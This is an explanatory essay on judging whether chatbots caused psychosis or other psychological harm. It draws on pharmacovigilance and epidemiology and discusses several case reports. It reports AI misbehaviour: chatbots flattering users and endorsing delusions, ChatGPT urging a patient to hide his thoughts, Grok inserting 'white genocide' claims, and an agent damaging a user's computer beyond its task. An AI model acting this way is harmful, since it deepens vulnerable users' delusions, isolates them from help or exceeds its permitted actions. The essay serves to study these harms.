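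Often, even the model cannot be identified. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Even with the conversations, they could not determine which model was involved in nine of the cases.

The same model can answer the same question differently depending on its settings, which include the instructions it receives. Some instructions come from the user, as with Ms. A's request for therapy. Others come from the developer in a system prompt, a text that the model receives with every conversation and that users normally don't see. Ezell and colleagues describe how a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A transcript of one of those conversations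 would have seemed inexplicable without the system prompt.

Earlier chats can have a similar effect. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose GPT-4o transcript is full of extravagant praise. Nothing in the transcript indicates he asked for it, but Shah and Morrin point out that he might have asked in a separate chat they did not have.

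An assessor needs the chatbot's actual words, because its outputs are the part of the exposure that can do the harm. A summary such as "validated his delusions" could cover anything from polite interest to active encouragement. In the Danish student's log, ChatGPT urged him to keep his thoughts from people who didn't understand him. This is much more specific than agreement, and it suggests one way the chatbot could have delayed his treatment.

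An AI system's output can be an action or a decision rather than text, and the person may never see it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, can change files or spend money. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and altered the system until the computer no longer worked. The exposure in that case was a series of commands. If an automated system rejected someone's loan application or benefit claim, the exposure would be the decision.

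Amount of use is the weakest substitute in the list. None of the three case histories gives hours of use. Moore and colleagues counted 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but a message can be one word or a whole uploaded document, and the count doesn't measure reading time. How much the amount matters also depends on the harm. In the bromide case, one reply could have been enough to send the man to an online shop, and after that the relevant dose was the amount of bromide he took. For Ms. A, the hours themselves matter because she spent them awake.

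The first sign of harm usually comes before the admission, which is the easiest date to find. The Danish student had been unwell for about eight weeks before he saw an emergency doctor. If he had begun a month of heavy use six weeks before the admission, that use would look like a possible trigger when counting back from the admission date. But it would have begun after the trip on which his family noticed the change, too late to have triggered it.

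### Who brought up the idea

Case reports have usually relied on what patients remember. A chat log records messages in order, so an assessor can see who first mentioned an idea and trace it through later messages.

Ms. A brought up her brother herself, wanting to know whether he had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She gave the chatbot details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". Its replies included a warning that it could never replace him, but also a long list of traces he had left online and a statement that she could build an AI that talked like him. Her conviction grew, and the reassurance that she was not crazy came later. So the idea did not come from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT contributed, it helped turn a wish or a suspicion into a certainty. Pierre and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion, writing that it played a "facilitating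 or mediating role".

But who mentioned an idea first is weak evidence of who is responsible for the belief. One of the people studied by Moore and colleagues began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The first mention of the character was harmless. An assessor would learn more from the first message in which the user treated the story as true, and from the replies just before it.

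Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) had a language model label whether each message in 19 donated logs endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with each turn. The influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either to their own later messages.

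The influence of a delusional message fades exponentially. If the message has initial strength *β* and decays at rate *λ*, its influence after *n* further turns by the recipient is *β*e^(−*λn*), measured in log-odds. For the user's influence on the chatbot, *β* was 5.68 and the half-life was 0.46 turns. For the chatbot's influence on the user, *β* was only 1.25, but the half-life was 0.81 turns. After three turns, the remaining influence is about 0.06 for the user's message and 0.09 for the chatbot's. Users therefore caused sharp, brief jumps in the chatbots' delusional content, while the chatbots' effect on users was smaller but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbots on their own later messages, and a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it.

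Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user, and it matched the logs much less well. So the chatbot's past messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. This is called Granger causality, but despite its name it is about prediction. Because a cause has to come before its effect, one would expect this finding if the chatbots were making people worse. But one might also see it if a user was becoming manic over the course of a night and the chatbot, picking up on the mood, often put the next idea into words slightly before the user did.

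There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to one person. All 19 people had volunteered their logs for research on harm from chatbots, and most came from a support group for people who felt harmed. The labels were also imperfect, since the majority of human raters agreed in about two-thirds of cases when the language model marked a user's message as delusional. The method can direct an assessor to the part of a log where something changed, but someone still has to read it.

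### When early illness drives the use

Illness can also come first and cause the heavy use, as mania caused the UCSF patient's showers. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. It is a serious possibility with chatbots because a person who is becoming manic has more energy, sleeps less and has many ideas to discuss.

Ms. A was already badly short of sleep when she first opened ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not cause that first loss. It was probably not a symptom either, since she had been on call. The next sleepless night is much harder to interpret. She may have stayed awake because the conversation absorbed her, or because she was already becoming ill, and either would leave the same timestamps. The words "supposed to find" may also mean that she believed she had a mission before the chatbot had said anything about her brother. If so, the illness may have started before the part of the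 exposure that matters. Akanksha Dadlani, a psychiatrist at Stanford who was not involved in the case, told Live Science in *Diagnostic dilemma a woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother* that a retrospective report like this one can establish only correlation. She is right that it cannot prove causation, but a log can still rule out some explanations, and this one rules out the possibility that ChatGPT introduced the subject.

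Reverse causation is less likely for the Danish student if his heavy use began a month before his family saw a change. But families can miss early signs, and giving a chatbot 200 pages of his diary might have been one. The diary could help establish the order of events, since it records how he was thinking before he uploaded it. If the later pages were already grandiose, the illness probably came first.

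Memories of early signs also need checking. His family recalled that he slept less than usual on the trip, but his smartwatch generally recorded around eight hours a night during the two months before admission. Both can be true if he slept badly on only a few nights. Either way, an assessor who relied only on the family would probably underestimate how much he slept.

In the bromide case, the poisoning could not have prompted the question to ChatGPT, because the man had not yet bought the bromide. His very restrictive diet and habit of distilling his own water suggest that he may already have had unusual ideas about food, but that is a different problem from reverse causation.

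An assessor has to check the order of events separately for each harm. Shah and Morrin's patient had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol before the transcript begins, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania. But he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department and said advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript contains such advice. ChatGPT could have contributed to the delay in his treatment without contributing to the onset of his illness, and an assessor who gave one verdict for the whole episode would miss this possibility.

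A long interval between first use and first symptoms makes reverse causation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. She also had a fever. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to chatbots going back three months. The illness began too late to explain why she started using chatbots, but it could have increased her use in the last week, so the assessor would want to know how the messages were spread over the three months.

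Hospital records without chat logs leave the order of events uncertain. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of patients in mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode. The raters classed only three of the 28 as cases in which a chatbot had brought on psychosis in a healthy person, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients fell outside that category. They classed 18 of the 28 as cases in which the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. The study defined a first episode as the first time a patient came to psychiatrists with psychotic symptoms, which can start well before that. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include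 chat logs.

The influence can also go both ways in the same person. In the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. They note that such messages might keep people talking or might be more common among people who are already deeply involved. If the chatbot's replies do keep people talking, some of the heavy use is an effect of earlier outputs, and an assessor should not attribute all of it to the illness.

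### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues describe three kinds of information that investigators need to find out why an AI agent caused harm: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs contain everything that went into the system and came out of it, including the system prompt, web pages it read, and any reasoning text the model wrote before answering. System documentation covers the system's exact version, how the developer trained it, and a log of changes between versions. Tool information includes what each tool allowed the agent to do, what it did, and any errors.

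The framework is meant to explain the system's behaviour. Judging whether the system contributed to one person's harm also requires records about that person, which are in the last row of the table below.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log with times | What the person asked and received, when, and for how long | The user, relatives with access to the device, the developer |
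| Saved memories, custom instructions and other chats | Why the system answered this person as it did | The user's account, the developer |
| System prompt and filter logs | Instructions and safeguards that the user could not see | The developer, or the company that built the product on its model |
| Version, change log and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | Which system produced the output, and how to run it again | The developer |
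| Tool records | Searches, purchases and other actions by the system | The developer, the tool's operator, sometimes the user |
| Medical notes, sleep data, diaries, messages and receipts | The first sign of harm, and the steps between output and harm | Hospitals, relatives, the person |

Some of these records are less informative than they seem. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning text does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer. Chat logs also often do not cover a user's whole history with chatbots, according to Moore and colleagues, and someone may have used a second account or another company's product. An idea that seems to appear for the first time in a log might have come from a conversation missing from the available records.

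The developer holds much of this material and may have an interest in the outcome. The material can also disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers use their systems with nothing stored by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs them. They also suggest secure ways for investigators to test the original system, because a company may have replaced that version before an investigation starts.

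More than six months after the Danish student left hospital, his psychiatrist could read the whole log only because the student still had it and chose to share it. People who are ashamed of what they wrote may delete their chats, and after a death the family may not be able to unlock the phone. Public databases cannot replace these chats; Ezell and colleagues found that those built from news coverage and voluntary reports lack activity logs, system details and tool information.

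Even a complete chat log records only the exposure, not when symptoms began. López González reports that researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. For a single patient, a doctor can start on the day of admission by asking which chatbots the patient uses, saving the conversations with the patient's consent, and asking the family when they first noticed something wrong.

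## Confounders and alternative causes

Ms. A's doctors could read her conversations with ChatGPT, but the chatbot was not the only possible cause of her psychosis. At the time, she was short of sleep, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had lost her brother. An assessor has to decide how each of these facts affects the claim that the chatbot contributed.

The lost sleep could matter in several ways. It would be an alternative cause if it was enough to make her psychotic by itself, and it could also confound comparisons between chatbot users and other people. It would be a partner cause, one that does harm only in combination with the AI system, if she could have coped with either the exhaustion or the chatbot but not both. Finding a partner cause is not evidence against the chatbot having contributed, since the harm required both. Drug questionnaires tend to cover all these possibilities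 with one question about other causes.

### Causes that need each other

Epidemiologists describe partner causes with the component-cause model, which *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates with a broken hip. A head injury permanently impairs someone's balance. Years later, the person slips on an icy path with no handrail and breaks a hip. The head injury, the ice, the choice of shoes and the missing handrail are all component causes. Together they form a sufficient cause, a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the harm. If any one of these had been different, the hip would not have broken that day.

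Different sets of causes can each be sufficient to produce the same harm. *Educational note* uses the example of a heart attack. The set might include smoking and oral contraceptives for a younger woman, but neither for an older man.

Because components work together, their shares of the harm can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

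| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose all the differences are causal. If the people who smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had smoked but never drunk, the rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

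The arithmetic is correct because some cases are counted twice. With neither habit, the rate would have been 1, so only 11 of the 12 cases depend on smoking or drinking. The two counts, 9 and 8, add up to 17, so at least 6 cases appear in both. Those people needed both habits to get cancer, and avoiding either would have spared them.

Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s dispute over this point. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to people's work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. The estimate may well have been too high, but this argument doesn't show that it was, because a case with several causes counts toward the share of each. An assessor would make the same mistake by attributing half of Ms. A's psychosis to lost sleep and 30% to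 the stimulant, and leaving only the remaining 20% for ChatGPT.

### What the Naranjo question does to a joint cause

On the Naranjo scale, a case loses 1 point if there are alternative causes that "could on their own" have produced the reaction, and gains 2 if there are none. Under a strict reading, a partner cause doesn't count, because it could not have done the harm alone. But assessors can rarely tell whether a cause could have acted alone. Going without sleep is enough to make some people psychotic and not others, and a hospital chart doesn't show which kind of person Ms. A is. An assessor who knows that sleep loss is sometimes enough will probably answer "yes" to the question about alternative causes.

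Two exposures might make someone ill only in combination. Each earns 2 points for coming before the illness and 1 more because doctors confirmed the illness objectively. Everything else is unknown. If the assessor treats each exposure as an alternative to the other, both score 2 points and are rated "possible". If the assessor recognises that neither could have caused the illness alone, both score 5 points and are rated "probable". So good evidence that one exposure was involved can lower the other's score, even though neither would have done any harm alone.

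A chatbot may have contributed to a harm even when there is a genuine alternative cause. *Sufficient component cause simulations* points out that a person can complete more than one sufficient set, and that the first one completed is responsible for the harm. Suppose lack of sleep and the stimulant would have made Ms. A psychotic by Thursday, but a night with the chatbot made her psychotic on Tuesday. The correct answer to the Naranjo question would be "yes", but the chatbot would still have contributed, because she became ill two days earlier. For an AI case, an assessor would do better to ask whether the other factor could have caused this harm without the chatbot, and if so, whether the harm would have been as early and as severe.

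### The reason for opening the chatbot

People who take antidepressants are more depressed, on average, than people who don't, because depression is the reason doctors prescribe them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the indication is the reason for treatment. Similarly, people often have a reason for confiding in ChatGPT. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) note in *Technological folie à deux* that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which makes frequent or long conversations with chatbots more likely.

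This makes surveys hard to interpret. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This pattern could arise because unhappy people go to chatbots for comfort or because personal conversations with chatbots make people unhappy. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both directions equally well, and they could not rule out an effect of existing psychiatric diagnoses.

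Following people over time helps somewhat. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company, as confounding by indication would predict. More use also predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, which is some sign of harm, but it did not predict a loss of connection on a broader measure. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* cites an earlier study in which mental health problems led to later dependence on AI, but dependence did not lead to later mental health problems.

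Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. Neither loneliness nor mental health status reliably predicted problematic use (use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life), but participants' motives did. A sample of 114 could easily miss a moderate effect of loneliness, so the study doesn't refute the larger one, but it is a good reason not to assume that a heavy user was in distress to begin with.

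Suh and colleagues also found that emotional use, meaning turning to AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties, accounted for almost all of the link between practical motives and later problematic use. The Danish student's use changed in a similar way when he uploaded his diary. An assessor should therefore record why the person first used the chatbot and when that reason changed. If the student was already in distress when he uploaded the diary, the distress is a possible alternative cause from that date, whatever he had used ChatGPT for earlier.

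### What to check when someone becomes psychotic

The table applies the most important checks to three patients whose psychosis involved ChatGPT. The third is the man in his thirties whose transcript was full of extravagant praise.

| Factor | Ms. A | Danish student | Shah and Morrin's patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | 36 hours on call, then a night with the chatbot | Mostly about eight hours a night by smartwatch | About 5 hours in total over six nights |
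| Stimulants | Methylphenidate, 40 mg a day | None | Cocaine |
| Other drugs | Venlafaxine, an antidepressant | A little alcohol | Psilocybin, ketamine, alcohol |
| Earlier illness | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no mania or psychosis | None | None |
| Family history | Anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder | None | None known |
| Bereavement | Her brother, three years earlier | None, but a close relative was dying | A parent, a few years earlier |
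| Other stress | On-call work | His thesis, serious illness in both parents, a foot injury | Work, gambling debts |

Dates matter for every row because a factor that had been present for years without making the person psychotic is a weak alternative cause, though it can still act together with another cause. Ms. A's grief and history of depression came before the week when she began losing sleep and using the chatbot. If she had also been taking methylphenidate for months without trouble, it is unlikely to have caused the psychosis by itself.

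The newest factor is not necessarily the only cause. Rothman and Greenland compare treating it as the only cause to thinking that a switch alone makes a light come on. People notice the switch because it is the last thing to change, but the wiring and the bulb are just as necessary.

Lost sleep needs special care as a possible alternative cause, because a chatbot can keep someone awake. The 13-year-old girl in the case described by Aquilina later said, "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". If those nights helped to bring on her mania, the chatbot did harm partly through lost sleep, and an assessor who listed that sleep loss as an alternative cause would be treating the chatbot's own effect as evidence against its involvement. For Ms. A, this could apply to the night she spent with the chatbot, but not to the sleep she had already lost on call.

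The list of possible causes should also include less obvious ones. The girl had a probable viral infection and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorder, and she had experienced bullying, romantic rejection and pressure at school. Any of these could have contributed alongside the chatbot, and several together might have been enough without it. About two months later she had a depressive episode, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That diagnosis makes it more plausible that she would have become manic at some point anyway, though not necessarily at 13.

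Earlier episodes are especially informative if the assessor can find out whether a chatbot was involved in them. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man with psychotic symptoms related to his frequent use of AI at work. He had a history of substance-induced psychosis involving anabolic steroids and cannabis. If he had the same kind of episode before he used AI, he could become psychotic without it. Outpatient notes are worth requesting as well as hospital records, because many people with psychosis have never been admitted for it.

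#### Few other causes: the Danish student

The student is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. His doctors agree, although they acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened. They reason mainly by elimination. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and his physical examination and blood tests were normal.

Ruling out other causes makes the chatbot a more likely one, but only to the extent that the list of other causes is complete. His parents' illnesses and his unfinished thesis were considerable strains. His age matters too, since bipolar disorder often begins in a person's late teens or twenties, sometimes with no family history and no obvious trigger. He was well and working full-time seven months after leaving hospital, but that is too short a time to rule out bipolar disorder. If he had another manic episode years from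 now without using a chatbot, the case that ChatGPT caused the first would be weaker.

#### Mania after drugs

Shah and Morrin's patient had a stronger alternative cause than either of the others. At a recreational event, he took roughly 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, a gram of ketamine and two lines of cocaine, and drank four beers. He then had about a week of euphoria, racing thoughts and hardly any sleep, during which he talked to ChatGPT at length for what he called "post-psychedelic integration".

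The timing fits the drugs as a cause, because he took them before the mania began. The evidence of general causation is also stronger for the drugs than for chatbots. HealthDay reports a study in which people who had needed hospital or emergency care for hallucinogen use were six times more likely to be diagnosed with mania within a few years. Some of that difference may be confounding, since people who end up in hospital after taking a drug may already have been less well than others, but there is no comparable evidence for chatbots.

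Before this, the patient had taken ketamine and psilocybin a few times a year and had used AI for several years at home and at work, and he had no psychiatric history. One explanation is that the drugs and the chatbot caused the harm together. A simpler one is that he took more of the drugs than usual this time, or a worse combination. Knowing his usual doses would help an assessor choose between these explanations.

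Shah and Morrin describe the chatbot's contribution as "speculative", but also conclude that it was one of several interacting factors in the man's behaviour, his engagement with treatment and the deterioration of his mental state. These statements are compatible only if one concerns the start of the illness and the other its later course. The drugs are an alternative cause of the start, but they may be a partner cause of the later course, acting together with the chatbot. A man who was not manic would probably have dismissed being told that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment".

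### When the person has died

When someone has died, investigators can't ask them about sleep, drugs or stress, but they can carry out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs the person's life and state of mind before death. The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman developed the method to tell suicides from killings in suspicious deaths, according to *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut*, and researchers soon used it to study the causes of suicide. Interviewers ask relatives and friends open questions and also use standard questionnaires that can lead to a psychiatric diagnosis.

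They then compare these accounts with medical notes, financial records and traces of the person's behaviour. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) calls this comparison the method's central principle, but notes that no protocol is universally accepted, so the result often depends on the investigator. Luca Walker's inquest shows why one informant is not enough, since his parents had not known he was struggling.

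An assessor can learn little from a list of someone's troubles without knowing how common those troubles are among other people. Researchers therefore ask the same questions about controls, people of similar age and sex who did not die by suicide. Chatbots are so common that finding one on a dead teenager's phone would hardly distinguish that teenager from the controls. Long conversations about suicide in the final weeks might do so, if controls seldom had them. Even then, the comparison would concern teenagers in general, and the assessor would still have to judge whether the chatbot contributed to this particular death.

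The main weakness is recall bias, as *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary* acknowledges. Informants already know the outcome, so they may search their memories for warning signs. They may also never have known about drinking or drug use. The Hungarian researchers tried to limit the bias by checking interviews against coroners' files and family doctors' records.

Relatives' accounts can be biased in either direction. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* warns that relatives may overstate how impulsive or aggressive the person was. In *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, researchers compared young people who had died by suicide with accident victims and with a community sample. On some measures, both groups who had died did better than the community sample, which suggests that grieving parents remember fewer problems. This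 makes accident victims useful controls, since their parents are grieving too. The researchers also note that calling a child depressed and vulnerable after death may help a family explain the suicide. Blaming a chatbot could also help a family explain a suicide.

Many families never take part in research on a relative's suicide. In *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide*, one of three coroners in the region withdrew consent for researchers to approach families, which affected more than a third of the suicides.

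A chat log avoids part of the recall problem because the person wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. But if relatives read the log before they are interviewed, it can change how they remember the last months. An interviewer could reduce this risk by asking about mood, sleep and school before discussing the log. The log is also easy to misread. Kaya and colleagues point out that someone's mood may seem to improve once they have decided to die, so calmer messages after a chatbot's reply do not show that the reply helped.

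### Whether vulnerability weakens the claim

Most of the people in these cases had some earlier vulnerability, but its significance is disputed. One view is that the illness was already there. MedBound Times' *What is “AI Psychosis”?*, a weak secondary source, reports that the psychiatrist Keith Sakata thinks AI can unmask psychosis but doesn't create it. Pierre and colleagues write that if chatbots merely encourage or worsen existing delusions, their role might be "more coincidental than causal". They find some support for this in Ms. A's second episode, when the chatbot gave her little encouragement. OpenAI has also pointed to earlier suicidal thoughts in its defense against the lawsuit over the death of the teenager Adam Raine.

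On the other view, vulnerability is one of the conditions under which chatbots do harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that users' vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' tendency to flatter and make things up. Dohnány and colleagues argue that the interaction creates risks that neither people nor chatbots would produce alone. Their evidence is limited, since their own test used conversations between two copies of a language model, one playing the user and the other the chatbot.

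Under the component-cause model, a chatbot causes harm if it unmasks an illness that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Making existing delusions worse is also a contribution, so it is wrong to call it "coincidental".

An example from Rothman and Greenland helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. Some strains of chicken develop yellow shanks, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees that only one develops yellow shanks and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn and others yellow, and concludes that diet is the cause. Psychiatrists who know that millions of people use chatbots without becoming psychotic are like the first farmer, while a family whose son had been vulnerable for years but fell ill only after he began talking to a chatbot is like the second.

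Vulnerability can still weaken the claim in a single case, because a vulnerable person is more likely to have fallen ill anyway. How much it does so depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose that in a year without chatbots, 20 of every 1,000 vulnerable people would become psychotic, and that with chatbots 30 do. Among everyone else, the figure rises from 1 to 3. Chatbots then harm far more vulnerable people, 10 extra per 1,000 compared with 2. But only 10 of the 30 ill vulnerable people would have escaped, compared with 2 of the 3 others, so the claim is weaker for any one vulnerable patient. (The chatbot may also have hastened some of the illnesses that were coming anyway, which would add to both figures.)

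Suppose instead that chatbots double the risk in both groups, from 20 to 40 in one and from 1 to 2 in the other. Half of the ill people in each group would not have become ill without chatbots, so being vulnerable makes no difference to the claim. A diagnosis in someone's medical notes therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself.

In data from Vanderbilt, Bergson and colleagues found that 16 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 14 of the 17 who had used AI without harm. The difference could be due to chance. These figures do not settle the question either, because every patient in the study had a psychotic disorder, and the comparison that matters is with vulnerable people who used chatbots and stayed well.

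In a single case, the course of the illness is more informative than the diagnosis. Alex Taylor, whom police shot, already had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Those diagnoses would do little to explain why he became ill when he did if he had been stable for years on the same treatment, but they would explain much more if he had been getting worse for weeks before the conversations changed.

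## Substitutes for stopping and restarting the exposure

The course of an illness is most informative when the exposure stops or starts again partway through. Doctors can often stop or restart a drug deliberately. Exposure to a chatbot usually stops because of something else, such as a hospital stay or a new version of the model, and several other things tend to change at the same time.

### Why restarting a drug counts for so much

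Hammad and colleagues give dechallenge less weight than rechallenge, since some conditions come and go by themselves. They also warn that nobody can accurately assess a dechallenge if the patient received a corrective treatment.

A positive rechallenge is harder to attribute to chance than a single reaction. Suppose a rash appears for unrelated reasons in one week out of 20. It will appear within a week of starting the first course of a drug 1 time in 20, but after both the first and second courses only 1 time in 400. This calculation assumes the two rashes are independent, which is a poor assumption for psychosis because someone who has had one episode is much more likely than other people to have another, with or without the exposure.

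Reports without this kind of support are often wrong. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* followed up 33 early reports of suspected reactions. Fourteen had good support from a rechallenge, the drug's known pharmacology or the unique nature of the reaction. Later work confirmed only seven of the other 19.

Girard (1987), in *Conclusiveness of rechallenge in the interpretation of adverse drug reactions*, argued that people often accept a rechallenge too readily as proof. The event may return for reasons other than the drug, such as the patient's expectations. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, therefore give a rechallenge more weight if the patient does not know that the drug has been restarted, or if the doctor compares the drug with a placebo.

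Expecting a drug to cause symptoms can affect whether a person reports them. Aronson (2021), in *When I Use a Word . . . N-of-1 studies and adverse drug reactions*, describes trials in 151 people who had reported severe muscle pain while taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Each person took either a statin or a placebo in six two-month periods, without knowing which. Their muscle symptoms were no different on the statin than on the placebo. If they had known when they were taking the statin, many might have had what looked like a positive rechallenge.

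The first exposure can also still be active when the second begins. In *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a patient's depression returned after doctors restarted a diabetes drug and raised the dose. The drug's half-life is about a week and the break lasted two weeks, so roughly a quarter of the earlier drug level remained in the patient's body. The case report treats the rechallenge as supportive evidence but not confirmation.

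Drug assessors mostly work without a rechallenge, which means restarting the drug to see whether the reaction returns. *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines* found that the skin reaction subsided after stopping in 52.1% of reports, but only 0.3% recorded its return after restarting. An AI case without a rechallenge is therefore no weaker in this respect than most drug cases. The bigger difficulty is that AI cases seldom include even a clear stop in exposure.

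### Fluoxetine and suicide attempts

Psychiatrists have used rechallenge to investigate suicidal behaviour, which depends partly on what a person feels and decides. *Reexposure to fluoxetine after serious suicide attempts by three patients* (Rothschild and Locke, 1991) describes three people who had tried to kill themselves while taking the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) and who then took it again. According to *Antidepressant Drugs and the Emergence of Suicidal Tendencies* (Teicher, Glad and Cole, 1993), all three developed severe akathisia, an intense inner restlessness. The patients said the restlessness made them feel suicidal and had led to their earlier attempts. The restlessness and the suicidal thoughts subsided when they stopped fluoxetine or added propranolol, a heart drug that can relieve akathisia.

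The psychiatrists could look for akathisia, the restlessness that seemed to come between the drug and the suicide attempt, instead of waiting for a second attempt. The response to propranolol also supports this explanation, since it suggests relieving the restlessness was enough to relieve the suicidal thoughts. An assessor of an AI case could likewise look for an intermediate step, such as staying up all night or hiding conversations from relatives, that returns when the person resumes using the system.

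This evidence still comes from three people and depends partly on their own explanations of what they had done. If they knew they were taking fluoxetine again, they may have expected to feel worse. Later events can also weaken the evidence from a positive rechallenge, as another patient's case shows. Teicher and colleagues describe a 29-year-old man, treated by a doctor named Hoover, who first had suicidal thoughts on fluoxetine and attempted suicide when he took it again. He later had suicidal thoughts on imipramine, a different antidepressant, and Hoover concluded that the thoughts were more likely a new feature of his depression. Massand and Dewan replied that both drugs could have caused them.

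Dechallenge can take months to show a result. *Emergence of intense suicidal preoccupation during fluoxetine treatment* (1990) describes six patients whose suicidal state lasted between three days and three months after they stopped the drug. An assessor who checked after a week would have recorded a failed dechallenge in some of them, even if fluoxetine had caused their symptoms.

A later study, *Prospective Study of Fluoxetine Treatment and Suicidal Behavior in Affectively Ill Subjects*, found no increase in suicidal behaviour with fluoxetine. The risk was somewhat lower than without treatment, though the difference could have been due to chance. This does not refute the three cases, because Teicher and colleagues had already suggested that antidepressants might lower the risk in patients who respond well and raise it in some who do not, and an average would hide the second group. But a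 causal judgment in the three cases cannot rely on a well-established general effect.

### Stopping and restarting use

The simplest substitute for dechallenge is for the person to stop using the chatbot. Ms. A apparently stopped in hospital, where her delusions went away, and they returned after she had started using it again. The details that Pierre and colleagues report make this much less convincing as a positive dechallenge followed by a positive rechallenge than it first appears.

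| | First episode | Recovery | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Apparently none | GPT-5, long conversations |
| Sleep | Very short | Clonazepam at bedtime when needed | Short, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate, a stimulant | 40 mg a day | Paused | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine, an antidepressant | 150 mg a day | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three in turn, ending with cariprazine | Stopped |
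| Delusions | Present | Gone within seven days | Present |

On the Naranjo scale, the chatbot would get 1 point for the recovery and 2 for the relapse. Methylphenidate would get the same points, as would venlafaxine if tapering counts as stopping. Lost sleep followed the same pattern. By Hammad and colleagues' rule, a dechallenge can't be judged accurately when the patient receives corrective treatment, such as the antipsychotics here. Ms. A recovered again within three days of going back on cariprazine, which suggests that the drug works for her but doesn't indicate what made her ill.

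The exposure was also different the second time. GPT-5 gave her delusions little encouragement, so if the encouragement was the harmful part, her relapse was not a rechallenge. She resembles Hoover's patient, who became suicidal again on a different drug. The relapse could mean that she would have become ill with any chatbot or none. It could also mean, as Massand and Dewan concluded, that both exposures contributed, perhaps because long conversations with either model absorbed her.

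Her later history may be more informative. After the second admission, she planned to use ChatGPT only for work. Suppose she goes through another period of short sleep on the same medicines, but without long personal conversations with the chatbot. If she stays well, the chatbot will look like a more important cause of her earlier illness, and if she becomes ill again, it will look like a less important one.

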